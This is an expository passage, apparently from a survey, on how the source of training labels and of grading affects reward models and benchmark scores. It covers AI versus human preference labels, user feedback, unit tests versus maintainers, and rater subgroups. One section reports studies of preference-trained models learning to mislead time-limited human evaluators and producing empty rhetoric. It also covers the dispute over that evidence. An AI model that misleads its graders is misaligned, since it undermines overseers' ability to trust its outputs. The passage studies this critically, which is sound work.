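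Comparisons between finished products have the same problem, with more possible causes for any difference. On JudgeBench, where a model must pick the correct one of two answers, Liu and colleagues' best 8-billion-parameter reward model trained only on curated preference pairs scored 76.6% on knowledge and 78.6% on coding. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, scored 67.5% and 100%. Developers typically train reasoning models like o3-mini heavily with verifiable rewards, so the pattern fits the table of typical errors. But o3-mini also works through a problem before it judges, and it started from a different base model. Either difference could also explain the 21-point gap on coding.

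Some combinations of task and training signal cannot be tested. For example, no program can verify that a letter of condolence is kind, so in practice nobody can measure how training with verifiable rewards would affect that task. A developer can still report that a model performs poorly on such tasks and name the main source of the training signal for them, as long as the report does not claim that the source caused the poor performance.

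### Human and AI labels for the same comparisons

Preference data can avoid the objection, because a person and a model can label the same pair. Early work after ChatGPT often presented AI feedback as a full replacement for human labels, but according to Lambert that work mostly tested chat. Later work with broader tests, including reasoning, did better by sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Miranda and co-authors proposed this kind of routing in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024).

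A later method, *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), finds the difficult pairs from the labels themselves. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. Each pair then gets a margin, which is the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o chose minus its score for the other. A large positive margin means the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. A margin near zero or below means the pair is hard or the label is wrong. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative margins and sends the pairs with the next-lowest margins to people for labeling. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels with large margins. After several rounds, the last reward model relabels the whole dataset.

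They tried this on HH-RLHF, a set of chatbot dialogues, and TL;DR, a set of summaries. Human labels for 6% of the dialogue data raised agreement with human preferences on separate test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. For summaries, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then trained language models on each version of the labels and measured how often their answers beat those of a model trained only on demonstrations:

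| Source of the labels | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on difficult pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Replacing all the AI labels with human ones raised the score by 6.5 points on dialogue and by 1 point on summaries, though the 1-point gain could easily be chance. An average gain of 3.75 points would describe neither task. The grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was itself a language model, but it did not favour the model trained on AI labels.

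The third row scores higher than the fourth with far fewer human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their filtering, which leaves noisy pairs out of the reward model's training. The third row therefore differs from the others in filtering as well as in source. Without filtering and repetition, five rounds of human labels raised agreement on dialogue only from 75.0% to 75.8%, whereas the full method reached 87.7%.

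Routing also makes provenance records misleading. It sends the difficult pairs to people, so a reward model will probably make more errors on human-labelled pairs than on AI-labelled ones. Someone who split the results by source without knowing this could wrongly conclude that human labels are worse.

Liu and colleagues compared labels directly. They took pairs that people had already verified, labelled them again in four ways, and measured agreement with the original labels:

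| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

People led the language models by 6 points on objective pairs and by 13 on subjective ones, which fits the expectation that AI feedback is weakest where taste matters. Combining the two scored 6 points higher than people alone on objective pairs but only 1 point higher on subjective ones. These scores measure agreement with the original labels, which may not be accurate. The labels came from people who had used language models, which favours the combined methods. The examples in the last row came from the same verified set, which favours that row even more.

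The "objective" category mixes different kinds of task. Liu and colleagues write that language models are more reliable than their annotators on maths and code, yet on objective pairs as a whole the models agreed less with the verified labels than the annotators did. Both can be true, because the objective pairs also include fact-checking and questions about film plots or research literature. Checking this would require splitting the objective pairs by task.

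The researchers also measured how much the labels improved training. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised a reward model's average score over several benchmarks by 0.1 points, while filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. A separate test varied the information and tools that annotators had. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points to a starting score of 71.0. With guidelines and other notes written by language models they added 1.1, and with search engines and language models as tools they added 3.2. The three sets of pairs in this test differed by up to 0.6 points at the start, so the gain of 0.4 may not be a real improvement. "Human preferences" thus covers procedures with very different effects, and a record that lists the source only as "human" would pool them. Since the gains are averages over benchmarks, they don't show which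 tasks improved.

### Feedback from users

User feedback costs almost nothing to collect, but most of it is hard to interpret. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and looked at what each user wrote next. About 82% of these messages expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Some of the negative messages were unfair, because users were complaining that the chatbot had refused a request it was right to refuse.

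Peng and colleagues had a language model sort the messages into five levels of satisfaction. They kept about 12,000 neutral messages that were close in topic and time to a positive one and discarded the other neutral messages. They also had the language model look for complaints about justified refusals, which led it to correct 572 labels. The resulting dataset had about 186,000 answers with scores from 1 to 4, and they trained reward models on it directly, without preference pairs.

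The PPE benchmark allows the result to be compared with ordinary reward models in two strata. One contains votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from different models. The other uses questions with known answers, such as maths problems. The strata use different scoring methods, so comparing models within a stratum is safer than comparing scores between strata.

| Reward model | Training data | Human preference | Correctness |
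|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward-8B | User feedback | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| Athene-RM-8B | Preference pairs | 64.6% | 62.0% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Preference pairs | 64.2% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | Preference pairs | 59.2% | 64.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Curated preference pairs | 70.6% | 75.1% |

Of the ten reward models that Peng and colleagues list, including two of their own, WildReward-8B ranked first on correctness and fifth on human preference. It also scored highest on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, at 69.7%, but lower than most on the easy pairs, where the other models do best. They suggest that real users complain about long but wrong answers, and that this feedback teaches a reward model to give less weight to style.

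The explanation is plausible, but this comparison can't confirm it. OffsetBias was trained on preference pairs and shows the same pattern of strong correctness and weak human preference scores. The models also started from different base models. The reward model in the table's last row, from Liu and colleagues' results, is a closer comparison because it and WildReward-8B both started from Qwen3 8B. It beat WildReward-8B by 8.1 points on human preference and 9.5 on correctness, so user feedback had no special advantage on correctness. But it also had about 140 times as much training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training signal's source either.

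Peng and colleagues' own ablation is much better evidence. They retrained the smaller model, WildReward-4B, without the 572 corrections and left everything else the same:

| Training data | Chat | Maths | Code | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the corrections | 79.3% | 75.6% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 80.0% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 28.5% | 97.0% |

The error appeared in the expected stratum. Without the corrections, the reward model had learned to penalise refusals, and it scored a harmful answer above a proper refusal most of the time. Scores for chat, maths and code changed by a point or less. The unweighted average of the five columns would have fallen by 7.6 points.

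The corrections also lowered the reward model's accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, from 97.0% to 72.0%. The paper's discussion does not address this drop. A developer who looked only at the refusal stratum would miss that the corrected model favored refusals too often. The refusal score also depended on the rescued positive messages, dropping to 68.3% when Peng and colleagues left them out but kept the corrections.

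### Weak labels for a strong model

A training signal can also be poor because its source is less capable than the model being trained. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had a small model supervise a large one, as a stand-in for a future in which people would have to supervise models that know more than they do. The experiment is old for this field, but it is one of the clearest examples of changing only the source of the labels and reporting the results by task.

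For each task they trained three models. The weak supervisor is a small model trained on correct labels. The strong student is a large model trained on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. The strong ceiling is the same large model trained on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

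If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only copies its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels has a PGR of 1. Because the measure compares the student's score on each task with that task's ceiling, it partly adjusts for differences in difficulty.

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, with differences in pretraining compute of up to ten million times. Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere, but by very different amounts:

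- **Language tasks** (22 datasets on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment): recovery was above 20% even with the weakest supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. Larger students recovered more.
- **Chess puzzles:** recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. With a given supervisor, larger students recovered less.
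- **Reward modelling** (predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT): recovery was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

The remedies that helped also depended on the task. One added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training in steps, with each model supervising a slightly larger one, helped on chess but gave only small gains on language tasks in early trials and none in reward modelling.

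Part of the shortfall came from students copying their supervisors' mistakes. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned some of the errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, which surprised the researchers because a larger network should be able to reproduce any pattern more easily.

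These figures may be too optimistic for the problem they are meant to represent. The students' pretraining data contained plenty of human writing about the same kinds of task, so the labels may have needed only to bring out what the students had already learned. A small model's mistakes may also be harder to imitate than a person's.

A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and the student has to stop training before it fits the supervisor's mistakes. For tasks with numerical outputs, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student outperforms the supervisor by at least the amount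 by which they disagree. A supervisor can be accurate and well calibrated on one kind of task but not on another, so a developer who relies on weak labels would need to check both properties separately for each kind.

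## Splitting results by who or what does the grading

Wrong labels can spoil a test as easily as they spoil training, so an evaluator also needs to know how much a score depends on the grader. An evaluator can measure this by scoring the same model outputs with two graders and reporting the gap between their scores in each stratum. Because the outputs are the same, the model can't be the reason for the gap. Usually one grader is cheap enough to score everything, such as a test suite or a crowd worker, and the other is slower but more trusted, such as an expert with plenty of time.

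### False accepts and false rejects

When the score is pass or fail, every output falls into one of four boxes:

| | Trusted grader accepts | Trusted grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap grader accepts** | a | b (false accepts) |
| **Cheap grader rejects** | c (false rejects) | d |

The false-accept rate is b / (b + d), the share of bad outputs that the cheap grader accepts. The false-reject rate is c / (a + c), the share of good outputs that it rejects. With n outputs in total, the cheap score minus the trusted score is (b − c) / n, so false accepts and false rejects cancel.

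Suppose a cheap grader scores 100 coding answers and 100 maths answers. On coding it wrongly accepts 20 and wrongly rejects 2. On maths it wrongly accepts 3 and wrongly rejects 21. That makes 23 errors in each direction, so the overall score it gives matches the trusted grader's, even though its scores are 18 points too high on coding and 18 points too low on maths.

The trusted grader can score only a sample, but that sample must include outputs that the cheap grader rejected. Evaluators often recheck only the passes, which lets them estimate b but not c.

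### Unit tests and maintainers

SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. For each issue, an agent writes a patch (a set of code changes), which is graded with unit tests. The projects' maintainers consider more than whether a patch works when they decide whether to merge it. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a comparison of grading by unit tests and by maintainers.

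The study recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, produced by five models from mid-2024 to late 2025. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. Nobody told the maintainers where a patch came from, though they could sometimes have guessed. Because the agents had no instructions to write tests, the maintainers ignored missing ones, which favoured the agents.

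The maintainers accepted about 68% of the human patches. METR therefore expressed every acceptance rate as a share of that figure, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. On this adjusted scale, scores from the unit tests were 24.2 percentage points higher than scores from the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

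The published figures are enough to fill in a rough version of the table. Five models on 95 issues, minus a few corrupted files, gives about 465 patches, and 265 of them passed the tests. A raw gap of 34.9 points implies that the maintainers turned down about 165 of those. For patches that failed the tests, METR mostly assumed that maintainers would have rejected them too. It checked the assumption on 31 patches covering 27 issues and found one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. Applying that rate to all the failures gives:

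| | Maintainers accept | Maintainers reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests pass** | about 100 | about 165 |
| **Tests fail** | about 7 | about 193 |

The tests' false-accept rate is about 46% and their false-reject rate is about 7%. The false-reject rate is unreliable because it is based on a single case and the 31 patches were not a random sample.

Maintainers rejected patches for reasons ranging from poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's standards, to breaking other code or failing to fix the issue. These reasons also show progress that neither score captures alone. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the maintainers' acceptance rate barely changed because many patches that would once have failed the tests now had only quality problems. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had just three more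 passing patches than Opus 4, but its code was better. GPT-5 had about as many passing patches as Opus 4, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all of pytest's patches, so its larger gap could equally reflect stricter project standards or one strict reviewer.

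The evidence on trends is weaker. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5), a difference that is significant only at the 10% level. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1).

METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. Each had one attempt at each patch and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise. Better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The 24-point difference was measured on agents from 2024 and 2025 using part of one benchmark, so subtracting it from a current model's score would not be justified.

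METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from August 2025, had found a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches themselves and judged none ready to merge, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took. This was weak evidence because it included only four passing patches and no outside reviewers, and the later study was designed to improve on it.

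### Tests that reject correct work

Unit tests can also be too strict. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, after finding serious faults in the older benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation.

An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and two separate reviews then examined them. In one, AI agents ran the code and inspected failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers assessed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

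Most of the fault types cause false rejects. Some tests require implementation details that aren't in the prompt, some prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests check, and some prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. But the audit also found tests that check too little and pass incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. A single pass rate can therefore include both false rejects and false accepts.

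Models can pass broken tasks. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses about unstated requirements could explain others. Adding 30 points to a model's score to correct for broken tasks would therefore be wrong. OpenAI's own models are scored on this benchmark, which gives the company an interest in blaming it, although the finding about lenient tests suggests that some scores are too high. The audit could also have missed faults among the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

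Reviewing every item is too expensive for most benchmarks. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, offer a cheaper way to choose which items to inspect. It needs only a record of which models answered which items correctly. They start from the usual assumption that a model's total score sums up its ability. It follows that the chance of model i answering item j correctly depends only on the model's ability θᵢ and the item's difficulty zⱼ:

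P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − zⱼ)))

The Rasch model, which comes from the theory of human exams, assumes that a stronger AI model is more likely to get any given item right. Success on one item should therefore never correlate negatively with success on another. An item that weak models pass and strong models fail violates this assumption, perhaps because its answer key is wrong.

Truong and colleagues ranked the items in each of nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other items, then gave the 50 most suspicious from each benchmark to experts. The experts confirmed flaws in 84% of these items on the benchmark where the method worked best. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the expert found 16 invalid questions that other researchers had missed in an earlier revision.

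Many of the GSM8K faults were in the grading program. For a question about the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". People who checked the results found about 30 of the first 100 questions invalid, and roughly 28 of those had grading problems of this kind. Anyone who read only the questions and the answer key would have missed these problems. As with the strict and loose scores on IFBench, the same answer could be marked right or wrong depending on the rule for reading it.

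This method is harder to use in stratified evaluation. Truong and colleagues show that items can also correlate negatively because they draw on different abilities. A sound but unusual stratum, such as poetry in a test that is mostly maths, could look like a cluster of faulty items. An evaluator who deleted them automatically would remove exactly the results that the average obscured, so the experts' review is essential. The method works best with results from 60 to 80 models and at least ten organisations, which public leaderboards have but a company's private test usually doesn't.

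### Human approval and correctness

People who grade in a hurry make errors too, and their error rate can change when the model changes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared human verdicts with correct answers before and after preference training. They used two small models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems, and sampled 250 questions for each task. The 35 evaluators for the passages had three minutes per answer. The ten for the programs, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the code. For the passages, the trusted grader was a set of labels from people who had no time limit. For the programs, it was a full suite of unit tests.

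The training signals were a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, a reward model built from human judgements of similar answers, and, for programs, the two easiest unit tests. The last imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests. Training raised human approval by 6.0 to 14.3 points and barely changed correctness. The evaluators' errors increased:

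| Task and training signal | All errors, before | All errors, after | False accepts, before | False accepts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The passage evaluators were poor graders from the start, because each question had two possible answers and guessing would have been wrong half the time.

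Later work has cast doubt on what caused the increase. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the passages. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the best it could do was learn to sound convincing. When they reran one of the three settings with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the same newer model and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text mattered.

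Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. They report that the original researchers defend the limited information as a realistic feature of human grading. Still, the original experiment is now weak evidence about what ordinary preference training does. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how often models act on it. In a separate experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), preference training raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to over 80%, and made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language more common on the Marketplace benchmark.

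The false-accept rates in the table of errors come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the same questions and with the same time limits, people approved far more of the model's wrong answers after training than before. A grader's error rate therefore depends on both the grader and the model, so an evaluator using a two-grader design needs to measure it again when the model changes.

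### Preference labels and correctness labels

Testing reward models involves the same choice between graders, because someone or something has to decide which answer in each pair is better. Early benchmarks often mixed preference labels with correctness labels. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) separated the two in PPE, the benchmark from the WildReward comparison. The preference half has 16,038 votes by 6,120 people. For the correctness half, they took prompts from five existing benchmarks, sampled 32 responses to each from the same model, and had programs mark them right or wrong. They left out prompts that the model almost always or almost never answered correctly.

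Reward models of the time showed large weaknesses on the correctness half. The best one, Athene-RM-70B, preferred the right answer in 79% of pairs on competition maths but 59% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On short programs, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 49% and internLM2-7B-Reward 44%, neither better than guessing. The baseline NaiveVerbosityModel, which apparently judges by length, given its name, scored 31% on programs. If it favours longer answers, then wrong programs were usually longer than right ones, and a reward model that had learned the human preference for longer answers would do worse than chance on them.

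The split is now common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) still reports PPE's two halves separately. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the split by sorting the items of five reward-model benchmarks into preference and correctness. They studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. One version learned to compare the answers on many criteria (breadth), another to solve the problem itself before judging (depth), and a third to do both.

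| Reasoning style | Preference | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| Breadth | 69.3% | 70.2% | 69.8% |
| Depth | 65.9% | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Both | 70.0% | 73.5% | 71.8% |

Breadth and depth each changed the overall score by less than a point, but breadth lost 2 points on correctness and depth lost 2.3 on preference. But after further training with reinforcement learning, the depth version scored higher than the ordinary one on both correctness and preference.

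Even a preference label reflects correctness as well as taste, because people partly prefer answers for being right. *RMGAP* (2026) removes the effect of correctness by comparing responses that differ only in style. The best of 24 reward models picked the preferred style in 70.0% of pairs, so a reward model that scores high on correctness may not have learned people's tastes.

### When the experts disagree

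All these comparisons treat one grader as the standard, but experts often disagree with each other. When Wen and colleagues compared two people's verdicts on the same programs, the correlation was 0.63. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agent review's fault categories in 74% of cases. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the patches their own projects had merged.

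The human baseline is METR's answer to this problem. It gives the trusted grader work that is already known to be acceptable and measures how often the grader rejects it. Suppose maintainers wrongly reject a share e of acceptable patches and never accept a bad one. Then

observed acceptance rate = true acceptance rate × (1 − e)

and dividing the observed rate by 1 − e recovers the true one. Here e is 0.32, hence the division by 0.68. The adjustment accounts for the whole difference between the raw gap of 34.9 points and the reported 24.2.

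The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be roughly 16 points with the lowest baseline in that range and 29 with the highest. The tests clearly overstated how much of the agents' work was mergeable, but the amount is less certain than the standard error of 2.7 suggests. The correction also assumes that maintainers are equally strict with both kinds of patch. If they recognised some human patches as already merged and approved them for that reason, the baseline is too high and the adjusted results understate the agents' performance.

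The maintainers also rated how far each patch had got towards being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. So most of their objections to human work concerned the last details, which are partly a matter of taste. Even when METR used a more lenient criterion and counted patches above that 80% mark as successes, the agents' scores were only about half their scores on the tests.

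Which grader to trust also depends on what the output is for. A maintainer's verdict matters most to a project that has to look after the code for years. Someone who needs a script to run once can reasonably care more about the tests, and might count many of the 165 rejected patches as successes.

A human baseline requires work that everyone already accepts as good, and open chat has no equivalent of a merged patch. Evaluators can still collect several ratings of each answer and report how much the ratings vary. But a correction like METR's treats disagreement as random error, which would be a mistake if the raters belong to groups that consistently want different things.

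## Whether rater subgroups judge differently

In one test conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters in the United States, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters called it unsafe. The history of racist violence in the US makes this gap plausible, but the conversation was picked out of 350, and chance alone would produce a few gaps this large between groups this small. To find out whether subgroups judge differently, an evaluator has to look at all the ratings and rule out other reasons for disagreement.

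### Four sources of disagreement

| Source | How it shows in the ratings | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Very fast answers, the same answer to everything, or different answers to a repeated item | Remove the ratings or train the raters |
| An ambiguous item or instruction | Careful raters in every group split on the same items | Rewrite the item or the instruction |
| A stable personal difference | A rater is consistently strict or lenient, including by the standards of their own group | Use more raters and report the spread |
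| A difference patterned by group | Raters agree more with members of their group than with outsiders | Report results by subgroup |

Only the last of these justifies splitting results by rater subgroup. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) uses a similar classification and points out that a majority vote treats every kind of disagreement the same way.

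Ambiguity is hard to separate from a difference in values. A rule that a chatbot should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" is vague, but anyone who tried to make it precise would have to decide whose idea of equality to use. But raters with the same values can also disagree because the task is unclear. Many safety datasets pair a user's message with a model's reply but ask for a single label, so some raters will judge the whole exchange and others only the reply. If judging the whole exchange is more common in one group, the result will look like a difference in values between the groups.

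Most datasets can't be used to separate the four sources because they have only three to five raters per item. If one rater in five dissents, any of the four could be the reason. Rater information is also often missing. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, don't report any rater demographics.

### Raters who contradict themselves

The most direct way to check a rater is to ask the same question twice. Political scientists have done this since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same policy question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that preference data have the same problem. Some raters have no opinion but answer because the task requires it. Others form an opinion on the spot, and it can change with the wording or the order of the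 options.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes, so inconsistency may not account for all of the 18.6%.

Self-consistency also sets a rough ceiling on agreement between people. Suppose each rater reports their real view on a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and gives the opposite answer by mistake the other 10%. A rater asked twice will then give the same answer only 82% of the time, and so will two raters with identical views. An evaluator who hasn't repeated any items could mistake the 18% disagreement between raters for a difference of opinion.

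Repeating items doesn't detect when raters interpret the same term differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can still rate repeated items consistently.

### Agreement within and between groups

The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha. It compares how often pairs of raters disagree with how often they would disagree if they assigned the same labels at random:

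alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If raters call 60% of items safe and 40% unsafe, labels assigned at random in those proportions would disagree 48% of the time. If pairs of raters actually disagree 36% of the time, alpha is 1 − 36/48 = 0.25. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random labelling. The correction for chance matters because raters who call 95% of items safe without reading them will agree about 90% of the time.

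In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) use this measure to compare groups. They calculate alpha for pairs of raters within a group, then a matching figure for pairs of one member and one outsider. The group association index is the first figure divided by the second. An index near 1 means that members agree with each other about as much as with outsiders, so the group label adds little information. Above 1, members agree more with each other. Below 1, they agree more with outsiders, which suggests that the label puts together people who have little in common. The index doesn't show which group is stricter.

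To test whether a result could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, keeping each person's ratings together, and recalculate the index many times. If the real value is higher or lower than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. An ordinary significance test would be wrong here because it would treat hundreds of ratings by one person as independent.

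### DICES

Google's DICES dataset was large enough for this kind of analysis. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe its more balanced part, which has 350 conversations between a chatbot and people who were trying to provoke an unsafe reply. They planned for 120 US raters in twelve equal groups, crossing three age groups (Gen Z, millennial, and Gen X or older) with four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). They recruited 123 people, had each of them rate every conversation, and then removed 19 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. That left 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters, 104 in all.

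Each rater answered 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "yes" made the conversation unsafe. About 60% of the resulting verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The table shows the agreement results from Prabhakaran and colleagues for some of the groups:

| Group | Raters | Alpha within group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latine | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
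| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.87 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Agreement was low in every group. Neither age nor gender had a detectable effect on its own. Among White raters, men agreed with each other unusually often and women unusually rarely, but the agreement index for White raters as a whole showed neither pattern.

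The evidence for these patterns is modest. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested 20 groups and found a significant index at the 5% level in six. Their test allows 5% at each end, so about two significant results would be expected by chance. After a correction for multiple tests, only the index for White men remained significant. That group had nine people, who chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. The pattern also appeared in combinations of ethnicity and gender, which the recruiters had not planned for. Some planned combinations of age and ethnicity were too small to test, with only two White millennials left after filtering. The results for ethnicity and gender are therefore exploratory and need confirmation with other raters.

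### Models with terms for rater, item and group

The association index looks at one group at a time. A multilevel model estimates several influences at once:

tendency to rate as unsafe = baseline + rater + conversation + group terms + error

The rater term captures how strict each person is, and the conversation term captures how unsafe each conversation seems to everyone. The group terms estimate what members of a group have in common beyond these two effects. An interaction term lets the effect of one attribute depend on another, so being a woman can make an Asian rater less strict but a White rater stricter.

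Homan and colleagues fitted such models to both parts of DICES together, with 252 raters in the US and India, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 verdicts. Ethnicity made no clear difference on its own, except for a mixed "other" category of seven people. Men and women probably differed, but the estimated chance that the difference was large was only 38%. Combinations of ethnicity and gender had stronger effects. South Asian women were substantially less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, and East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call one unsafe. Age also had a strong effect, but the paper contradicts itself on the direction. Older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the text, but fewer "unsafe" ratings according to a figure caption.

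The largest differences were between phases of data collection. The estimated chance that a South Asian rater would call a conversation safe fell from 63% in the first phase to 11% in the third. The third phase used different conversations and recruited only in the US, so the drop can't be attributed to ethnicity alone.

The models also show how much of the difference between groups comes from differences between individuals. With only the rater and conversation terms, the model accounted for about 59% of the variation. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and phase raised this to about 60%. Demographics add almost nothing for raters whose ratings are already on file, because the rater terms have already absorbed whatever members of a group share. The group terms can still help with a new rater, who has no rater term yet.

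### Different harms, different groups

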